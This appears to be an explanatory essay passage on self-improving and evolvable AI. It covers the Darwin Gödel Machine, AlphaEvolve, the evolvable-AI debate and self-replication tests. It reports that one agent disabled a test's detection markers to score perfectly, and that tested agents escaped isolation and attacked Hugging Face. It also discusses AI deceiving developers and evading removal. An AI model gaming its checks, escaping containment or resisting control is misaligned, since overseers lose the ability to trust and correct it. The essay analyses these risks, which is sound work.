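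Zhang and colleagues keep every working agent in an archive, which at first contains only the original. The process then repeats these steps:

1. Choosing a parent. The system picks an agent from the archive at random, favouring those that solve more test problems and have fewer working offspring.
2. Finding a weakness. OpenAI's model o1 reads the parent's code, the record of a task it failed and the official tests for that task. It then proposes one general improvement, written like a request to a software engineer.
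3. Rewriting. The parent, running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, makes that change to a copy of its own code.
4. Testing. The new agent attempts ten programming tasks. If it still runs and can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the strongest agents attempt 200 in total.
5. Storing. Every agent that can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

The chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

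1 ÷ (1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1 ÷ (1 + n),

where a is the share of tasks the agent solves and n is its number of working offspring. An agent that solves 20% of tasks and has no offspring gets a weight of 0.047. One that solves 50% and has four gets 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, so the system is about twice as likely to choose it. By the time the stronger agent has nine working offspring, the two are almost equally likely. Weak agents therefore keep some chance of starting a successful line.

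This way of choosing parents resembles POET, which also builds on solutions from unpromising places. A system that kept only improvements would have discarded two of the best agent's ancestors in the run on SWE-bench, a collection of real problems from software projects. Those two agents, from iterations 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents.

### Scores and what produced them

Zhang and colleagues ran the process for 80 iterations on SWE-bench, and separately on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages. They also ran three simplified versions. The first kept no archive and always rewrote the latest working agent. In the second, the original agent, rather than its descendants, made all the changes. The third always chose the highest-scoring agent as the parent. The table gives the percentage of tasks the best agent solved.

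| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 20.0 | 14.0 |
| Full system | 50.0 | 38.0 |
| No archive | 23.0 | 14.0 |
| Original agent makes all changes | 39.0 | 28.0 |
| Always the best parent | 39.7 | 30.0 |

The archive made the largest difference. Without it, one bad rewrite damaged everything that came afterwards.

The version in which the original agent made all the changes is the most relevant to recursive self-improvement. It gained 19 points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 for the full system, so nearly two-thirds of the improvement didn't require the agents to become better at improving themselves. The other 11 points suggest some recursive benefit. But the full system took two weeks to run and cost more than twice as much, about $22,000 compared with about $10,000 for each of the first two reduced versions.

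The Polyglot scores in the table come from only 50 tasks, so the 10-point gap between these two versions amounts to five tasks. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so its result was repeatable. But choosing the best of many agents on a small test favours those that happen to suit that test. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the best agent scored 30.7%, up from 14.2% for the original.

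The changes were sensible but not very original. Agents learned to view part of a file, to replace specific text instead of overwriting the whole file, and to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best. On SWE-bench, the best of these agents performed about as well as the leading human-designed open-source agent, but worse than the best commercial ones.

Some of the improvements also helped other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent evolved on SWE-bench solved 59.5% of a 200-task sample, compared with 19.0% for the original agent. The agent evolved on Polyglot scored 36.8% with the same model, barely more than the original's 35.6%. Zhang and colleagues conclude from both results that the improvements generalise, but the Polyglot figures give little support for this.

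About 51% of the new agents in the SWE-bench run could still edit code, whereas random mutations nearly always break ordinary machine code. Rewriting a whole tool is also a much larger change than flipping a bit. Language models therefore remove the obstacle that stopped EURISKO and genetic programming, at least for changes of this size.

### Gaming the test, and what stayed fixed

Zhang and colleagues also used the system to address a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When its input was very long, the model sometimes wrote that it had run a tool and described the results without having run it. To measure this, they had the agent's program add special markers whenever the model used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model had imitated a tool call.

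One agent got a perfect score of 2.0 after only two rewrites by removing the code that added the markers, although agents had been told to leave the markers alone. The fault remained, but the test could no longer detect it. Another agent reduced the fault without cheating and scored 1.67, so selection by score alone would have favoured the agent that cheated. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checking code from the agents, and found that this kind of cheating was more frequent when the code was visible. They also inspected logs and code changes from the main experiments and found no sign that agents had memorised answers.

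In February 2026, OpenAI reported serious flaws in SWE-bench Verified, the version of the benchmark that Zhang and colleagues had used. It audited 138 problems that models often failed and found faulty tests in at least 59.4% of them. It also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training. The 50% score is therefore a poor measure of absolute skill. The comparison between versions of the agent is less affected, because they all used the same model and problems. However, a better agent program could also help the model use answers it remembered.

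Much of the system never changed. People chose the benchmarks, and the agents could not alter the rules for selecting parents or keeping the archive. Above all, the language models stayed fixed. A rewrite could give Claude a better editing tool or a second attempt, but not knowledge or reasoning ability that it lacked. Zhang and colleagues suggest that later systems might rewrite the code that trains the model. They didn't attempt this because training is expensive and would have made the experiment much more complicated.

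### Related systems

*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes two other systems that can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves, and reports that they achieved gains in more than one field. The first, Gödel Agent, appeared in 2024, before the Darwin Gödel Machine, and the second, Hyperagents, followed in 2026.

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) covers two other self-modifying systems. The Huxley-Gödel Machine rates an agent partly by how well its descendants do, because in the Darwin Gödel Machine an agent's own score was an imperfect guide to how well its descendants could do. Live-SWE-Agent writes and changes its own tools while it works on a task, so it doesn't need a separate evolution phase. Like the Darwin Gödel Machine, both systems improve the program around a language model, not the model itself.

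### AlphaEvolve and similar systems

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, evolves programs other than itself. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), the system keeps a population of programs, each representing a possible solution. A language model writes altered versions of some of the better ones, and an evaluator, usually supplied by the user, scores the new versions.

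*Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists scheduling work in data centres and designing circuits among the uses of AlphaEvolve. Google DeepMind also reported a method of multiplying two 4 × 4 grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. Volker Strassen found in 1969 that 2 × 2 grids need only seven, and applying his method twice multiplies 4 × 4 grids with 49.

Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve had sped up a calculation used to train Gemini, the family of models that AlphaEvolve runs on, and that this shortened Gemini's training by 1%. An AI system had therefore helped slightly to produce its own successor. This is very far from an intelligence explosion, since even if each generation cut training time by another 1%, it would take 69 generations to halve it.

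Other groups have built similar systems. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source one that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks. The approach therefore doesn't depend on one company's private software.

High scores don't show whether a system has found a new idea. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examined 121 runs of four such systems, none of them AlphaEvolve, on 16 problems in mathematics and competitive programming. The runs produced 10,672 different programs. The most common change was adjusting numerical settings. Changes to a program's basic structure were less common but more likely to raise the score. About 30% of the lines the systems added were exact copies of lines they had previously deleted.

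Progress also tended to come in a few jumps. Each run had 100 rounds, but in a typical run only four to six steps separated the starting program from the final best one, and most of the other attempts were dead ends. On the competitive programming problems, Pelleriti and colleagues checked whether gains on the public tests carried over to hidden ones. Two of the four systems overfitted on at least 30% of the problems they attempted, meaning they did better on the public tests at the expense of the hidden ones. These runs were too short to show what a much longer search would find, but the results are a reason to doubt that a rising score always means a better algorithm.

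AlphaEvolve also needs a lot of help from people. The user has to describe the problem, supply an initial program and decide how to score the results. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months discovering constraints they had not stated and adjusting the rewards until AlphaEvolve produced valid solutions.

### How much AI research does AI do?

Besides evolving programs, AI research requires choosing questions, designing experiments, training models and interpreting results. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development work, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the figure is not an independent measurement. The company has found no sustained twofold acceleration in its AI development.

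The two findings are compatible. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the other 74% took as long as before, the whole would take 74% of the original time, a speed-up of about 1.35 times (1 ÷ 0.74). The true effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, because researchers have to check what Claude does and a large training run takes about as long no matter who designed it.

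The rise from less than 1% to 26% in six months is fast, but it measures who leads the work rather than how much the resulting models improve. If AI research were already improving itself recursively, each gain in Claude's ability should make the next one come sooner, so sustained acceleration in those gains would be better evidence than a larger share of the work.

### Do these systems refute the sceptics?

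The Darwin Gödel Machine copies programs, which then make the changes themselves, and selects among the results. About half the variants work, and the tests reward programming, a skill with very wide uses. A run costs thousands of dollars and needs far fewer operations than the 10^41 in Cotra's estimate for evolution. This shows that some self-modifying software can become more capable. If such a system could also retrain its own model and test the results well, there is no known reason it would have to stop below the human level.

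Sceptics can reply that the language model supplies the intelligence. It learned to program from an enormous amount of human-written code and text. If random edits replaced the model's proposals, the search would run into the same difficulties as earlier attempts to breed programs. People also built the first agent, the archive and the tests. On this view, these systems continue human engineering and have little in common with a virus that mutates by chance.

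The reply is correct about where the ability came from, so neither the Darwin Gödel Machine nor AlphaEvolve is evidence for unintended emergence or deliberate blind evolution. But this doesn't limit what guided evolution can achieve. Human scientists also learn most of what they know from other people and still make discoveries. A machine that reached general intelligence by building on human writing would still be strong AI.

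It is less clear whether guided evolution can continue for long enough. Zhang and colleagues don't know whether a longer run would keep producing gains, and a fixed language model probably limits how far the agent can improve. Retraining the model could raise that limit, but it would also make mistakes in the tests more harmful. In one experiment, an agent learned to remove markers from a log, which did little harm. If the same thing happened while a system was training its successor, every later generation could inherit the result.

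## Language-model agents that could copy themselves and evolve

In April 2026, the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels warned in the journal *PNAS* that AI may soon become evolvable. According to their abstract, reprinted by The Living Library, evolvable AI systems are those whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. The most likely candidates are language-model agents, which use tools to carry out tasks on a computer.

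Evolution in Tierra started with Ray's ancestor program, which could only copy itself. Evolution among language-model agents would start with software that can already write programs, search the web and follow instructions in plain language, but doesn't normally copy itself.

### Breeders and ecosystems

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish two ways AI could evolve. In one, the breeder scenario, people decide what counts as success and control which versions get copied. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* lists existing examples. Researchers have evolved better prompts, the written instructions given to a language model. Another system, AutoML-Zero, evolved short programs from basic mathematical operations and rediscovered some core ideas of machine learning.

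In an ecosystem scenario, nobody chooses the scoring criteria. Versions become common simply by spreading, holding on to resources or evading limits. Tierra worked this way, although Ray confined it to a simulated computer.

The three researchers expect far more trouble from ecosystems, because selfish copying has reliably produced cheating, parasitism and manipulation even in very simple systems. None of this requires intelligence. The rabies virus, which has no brain, changes the behaviour of mammals in ways that help it spread. For this reason, they think the point at which AI can evolve towards greater complexity may matter more than the point at which it matches human intelligence. Their warning is mainly about control, and it would still apply if evolution never made AI more intelligent.

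They also expect control to become harder once it starts to fail. A measure that stops most self-copying agents would leave the ones that can get around it, as antibiotics leave resistant bacteria.

### Variation from a language model

A language model makes the greatest difference to the second of the five conditions for blind evolution, variation that does not destroy function, because the changes it writes often leave a working program, as they did in the Darwin Gödel Machine. A model can also take working code from elsewhere. Bacteria often become resistant to a drug by acquiring a gene that an unrelated species has already evolved, which is much faster than waiting for the right mutation. Rob Brooks explains in *The evolution of AI* (Open Forum, 2026) how an agent might do the same. It could predict which abilities it needs to survive and copy itself, then search the internet for code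 that provides them.

Agents could also pass on what they learn, which animals can't do through their genes. An agent that works out how to use an unfamiliar program could save the solution in its notes, and every later copy would start with those notes. HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* gives this inheritance of acquired traits as one reason AI might evolve faster than living things.

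Agents that could copy themselves would not necessarily evolve. *Does self-replication imply evolvability?* (LaBar, Adami and Hintze, 2015) reports a search of 3 billion random sequences in Avida that found 170 self-replicators, or about one in 18 million. Most could evolve, but some were "evolutionarily sterile". An agent could be sterile simply because computers copy files almost perfectly. If it only copied its files, its offspring would be identical, and selection would have no differences to act on. To evolve, agents would have to change their prompts, notes, tools or weights, and their copies would have to inherit the changes.

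Deliberate changes also make the process less like evolution in nature. *The Selfish Machine*, by the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich, uses a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who treats natural selection as a matter of degree. In clear cases of natural selection, offspring differ slightly from their parents and inherit only from them. AI developers borrow ideas from competitors and replace whole designs at once, so AI systems have mixed ancestry and change in large steps. Redesign is usually quicker than mutation, so these differences don't slow AI development, but they weaken predictions about AI that are based on how animals and microbes evolved, including the prediction that AI will become selfish.

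### Hendrycks's argument

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks made that prediction in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). His argument does not need agents that copy themselves, because companies can do the copying. It runs roughly as follows:

1. There are many AI systems, and they differ from each other.
2. Some do better than others in a competitive market, so people keep and copy more of their features.
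3. Later systems resemble the successful earlier ones.
4. These are Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, so AI systems will evolve by natural selection.
5. Natural selection usually favours selfishness. Altruism evolves only in special circumstances, for example between relatives or between partners who can return favours, and those circumstances are unlikely to hold for AI systems far more capable than people.
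6. Advanced AI will therefore tend to become selfish and seek dominance, and it may do so quickly because software generations are short.

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions but reject the conclusion, because dog breeding meets them too. Dogs vary, they inherit traits, and some leave more puppies than others. But breeders don't let dogs that attack people reproduce, so competition among dogs has mostly made them friendlier. Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* says domestication depends on who controls reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated, since most roam unsupervised. AI systems are clearly domesticated at present, because companies decide which models to train, release and withdraw, and they mostly want obedient ones.

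This reply is convincing against the claim that competition leads to selfishness, but it holds only if humans supervise how the AIs reproduce. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that superintelligent AIs that reproduced without human supervision could be a grave danger.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think the comparison with farm animals is too comforting, because breeding a cow to give more milk doesn't make it better at escaping, whereas developers select AI for cognitive ability, the trait that lets people control other species. Boudry replies that chess programs have become far stronger than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control.

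Chess programs are a weak test because their abilities are useless outside chess. An agent that can write code and operate servers already has some of the skills it would need to escape. But Boudry is right that having a skill doesn't give a system any drive to use it against people. He thinks such a drive must be programmed in or come from thousands of generations of blind selection.

Many AI safety researchers would dispute that. According to the theory of instrumental convergence, a system with almost any goal has reason to keep itself running and gather resources, since both help it reach the goal. If so, an AI could resist control without having evolved. *The Selfish Machine* leaves this theory aside, and Boudry elsewhere calls it weak and speculative. The domestication reply therefore addresses only the evolutionary argument for dangerous AI.

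### Do many breeders add up to blind selection?

The 2026 exchange was largely about how many people do the selecting. Anyone can download, alter and share a model whose weights are public. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that this looks more like ecology than husbandry. A company may select for docility, but then a social media platform selects for engagement, and criminals select for skill in attacking computers. Traits that the company bred out could later return.

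Boudry replies that domestication has nearly always worked this way. Thousands of medieval farmers developed crop varieties without a central plan. He adds that breeders with different goals select for different traits, as they have with dogs, which makes AI less likely to converge on one selfish type. If criminals breed an AI for attacks, the harm comes from the criminals' goals.

Darwin's account of domestication suggests that the line is less sharp than either side claims. *The concepts of “domestication” and “artificial selection”* explains that he distinguished methodical selection, in which a breeder aims at a particular result, from unconscious selection, in which traits accumulate without anyone intending it. He thought unconscious selection was fundamental to domestication, because natural selection continues even in surroundings that people have made.

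Something similar could happen with AI if each user keeps whichever assistant is more pleasant to talk to. Flattering assistants would spread, even if every user said, when asked, that they wanted honest advice. Many people choosing separately can therefore produce a trait that none of them wanted. Each of them can still drop an assistant that causes obvious trouble, but feral agents would go on copying themselves after everyone had decided to get rid of them.

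### Is the Darwin Gödel Machine still breeding?

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry say some current techniques are edging closer to an ecosystem. Their most striking example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, the coding agent that rewrites its own program. They point out that its open-ended search improves both its test scores and its ability to write code. Boudry considers it plain breeding, because people chose the tests that determine which agents have offspring, and no agent reproduces outside the experiment.

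Boudry is clearly right about who controls copying. The agents could not change the rules for choosing parents, and the researchers could end the run at any time. But a breeder can be fooled, as when one agent got a perfect score by disabling the check it was supposed to pass.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, make this point more generally. Nobody can predict a complex model's behaviour from its weights, so developers have to rely on tests, which can miss rare failures. For example, if a model passes 10,000 independent tests without a dangerous failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at 95% confidence. If people used it for a million similar tasks a day, it could fail dangerously about 300 times a day.

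Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, grants that this carries some risk but notes that until recently breeders had worked this way for thousands of years, selecting dogs by looks and behaviour without knowing anything about genes. However, a breeder who overlooks a rare flaw gets a few bad puppies, whereas a company can run millions of copies of the same flawed model.

They also disagree about deception. Müller and colleagues argue that an AI that deceives people gains leverage over them, and could use that leverage to acquire further abilities, including copying itself with inherited changes. Boudry thinks that language models produce only the appearance of deception, because they learned from text by people who sometimes deceive. A moth whose wing pattern fools birds leaves more offspring, so the genes for that pattern spread, but a language model's future copies don't depend on whether it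 fools anyone. If anything, he says, deception counts against a model, because companies retrain models that they catch deceiving.

That last argument works only for deception that companies catch, and retraining could leave in place whatever the tests miss. *Evolving AI* (2026), a commentary on the *PNAS* paper, raises a similar concern, that a system bred in isolation might trick its developers into thinking it is safe and releasing it. Nobody has yet followed deception through many generations of models, so there is no direct evidence for either outcome.

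The two sides disagree less about policy. Müller and colleagues want people to keep complete control over the reproduction of AI systems. They appeal to the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay protection against irreversible harm. Boudry distrusts that principle and blames it for needless opposition to nuclear power and genetically modified crops, but he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

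### What agents can do so far

In April 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, published a set of tests called RepliBench. The tests cover the component skills of self-replication, such as obtaining computing power, acquiring a model's files, and starting a copy and keeping it running. Given ten attempts, the best model at the time had a better than even chance of success in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, but in only 9 when AISI used the hardest versions. AISI concluded that current models were not a credible threat but were improving quickly. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, it reported that success on its self-replication tests had risen from 5% in 2023 to 60%. It cautioned that the tests were simplified and that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

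Müller and colleagues' statements changed within a few months. According to The Brighter Side of News, they acknowledged in their April paper that no known agent could fully replicate itself and that people still did all the maintenance. In July, they cited a 2025 study as evidence that AI systems had copied themselves without an explicit request, and a 2026 study as evidence that such systems had made unauthorised copies by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. Both statements can be true, because making a copy in a test is much easier than keeping it running afterwards, when someone has to pay for its electricity and someone else is trying to delete it. Müller and colleagues also say that the copying seen so far is "not yet a consequence of evolution".

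Whether copying could turn into evolution depends on the system around the model. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose checking for five properties:

- The system can start new copies of itself.
- Changes to its prompts, memories, tools, code or weights persist and pass to later copies.
- Something produces such changes, for example when an agent rewrites its own tools.
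- Some versions do better than others, whether in tests, in the market or at avoiding removal.
- The system can act on the outside world, for example through a web browser or rented servers.

Their example of a system that meets some of the conditions for evolution is Continual Harness, in which an agent revises its own prompt, skills and memory during one long run. It has lasting changes and a source of variation, but selection needs a population of versions that leave different numbers of descendants, and Continual Harness has only a single agent.

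In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their isolated environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The evaluation organisation METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined in. The agents could reach the outside world and pass messages to each other, but they ran on models that OpenAI had trained. The attack did not create a line of altered models that could inherit changes and compete over generations.

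### If some agents went feral

Boudry thinks self-copying agents will probably get loose eventually, by accident or because someone releases them. Domestication does not guarantee against this. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of domesticated animals and plants that returned to the wild, reports that many do well there even though domestication usually leaves a species less suited to the wild.

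Boudry expects an arms race rather than a catastrophe. Computer viruses and antivirus software have competed for decades without either side winning permanently, and parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. Defenders would also have obedient AI systems to help them. The comparison with viruses is only partly reassuring, because an ordinary virus can't study a new defence and write a way around it. Boudry acknowledges that early humans broke the biological pattern by driving many large animals to extinction, but he thinks feral AIs would be in a weaker position because they would face other AIs of similar ability.

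### Humans and AI as one evolving unit

The evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey has suggested that humans and AI, treated above as separate, might instead become parts of a single unit on which selection acts. Separate organisms have combined this way before, as when the bacteria that became mitochondria merged with their hosts.

*Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) considers three ways it might come about. AI systems that never reproduce could change the conditions under which people have children, until success depended on working closely with AI. AI systems that do reproduce could form partnerships with people, like those between species that live together. Or parents could pass AI systems on to their children. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (Rainey, 2023) illustrates the last possibility with an imagined society that gives each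 child an AI derived from the ones its parents used. Each human-AI pair would then have parents and offspring of its own, so selection could favour some pairs over others.

That would be slow, because ten human generations take at least two centuries. The process could be much faster in Rainey's example of a business. Businesses compete, but they don't normally have offspring. If an AI system held a company's routines, training methods and ways of making decisions, someone could copy it into a new setting, where it would recruit staff and produce a company much like the first. Competition would then favour the companies that reproduced most reliably, and those companies might keep the employees who followed the system's instructions.

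Rainey warns that humans would not necessarily control the combined unit. Mitochondria descend from one of two cells that merged. They have lost most of that cell's genes and now supply energy to a larger cell, which is largely controlled by the nucleus, a descendant of the other. Humans could end up in a similar position even though they created AI.

He acknowledges that this is speculative. *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), an announcement from his institute, the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, points to people's growing dependence on AI as an early sign that the two are becoming an evolutionary unit. But people also depend on electricity without forming such a unit with the power grid, and humans and AI do not yet reproduce as a whole. Open Forum is also cautious about the *PNAS* paper's suggestion that AI could be a major transition in evolution, because the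 trends the paper cites, such as growing complexity, also occur on a smaller scale in ordinary evolution.

### General ability comes first

Evolution would have had to create intelligence from almost nothing in Tierra, Avida or computer viruses. Language-model agents get their general ability from training on human writing, before they copy themselves. If they began to evolve, selection would act first on how well they persisted and on tendencies such as hiding, acquiring computing power or ignoring a command to stop. A lineage could therefore become much harder to remove without becoming any better at mathematics or law.

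It might even become less intelligent. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, is 140 gigabytes and takes about three hours to send over a 100-megabit connection. A model with 8 billion weights takes about 21 minutes and runs on far cheaper hardware. Unless the larger model's extra ability helped it make more copies, the smaller one would spread faster, just as short programs did in Tierra.

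Greater ability might well help, however. An agent that had to earn money for its servers would benefit from being good at many kinds of work, so its environment could select for general cognition, which a virus's environment never has. But stealing computing power might be easier than paying for it, and Tierra's parasites suggest that evolution would find such shortcuts.

Feral agents would also struggle to train a better model themselves. With 1,000 stolen graphics chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 operations a second, they would need about 40 years to match the computation used to train Grok 4. They could improve themselves with less computation by adjusting existing weights, writing better tools or combining models. If they started just below the human level, such changes might take them past it. This would be guided evolution, since a trained model would be proposing the changes. But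 the easiest way to become more intelligent would be to switch to a newer model whenever a company published one, and the added intelligence would then come from that company's training.
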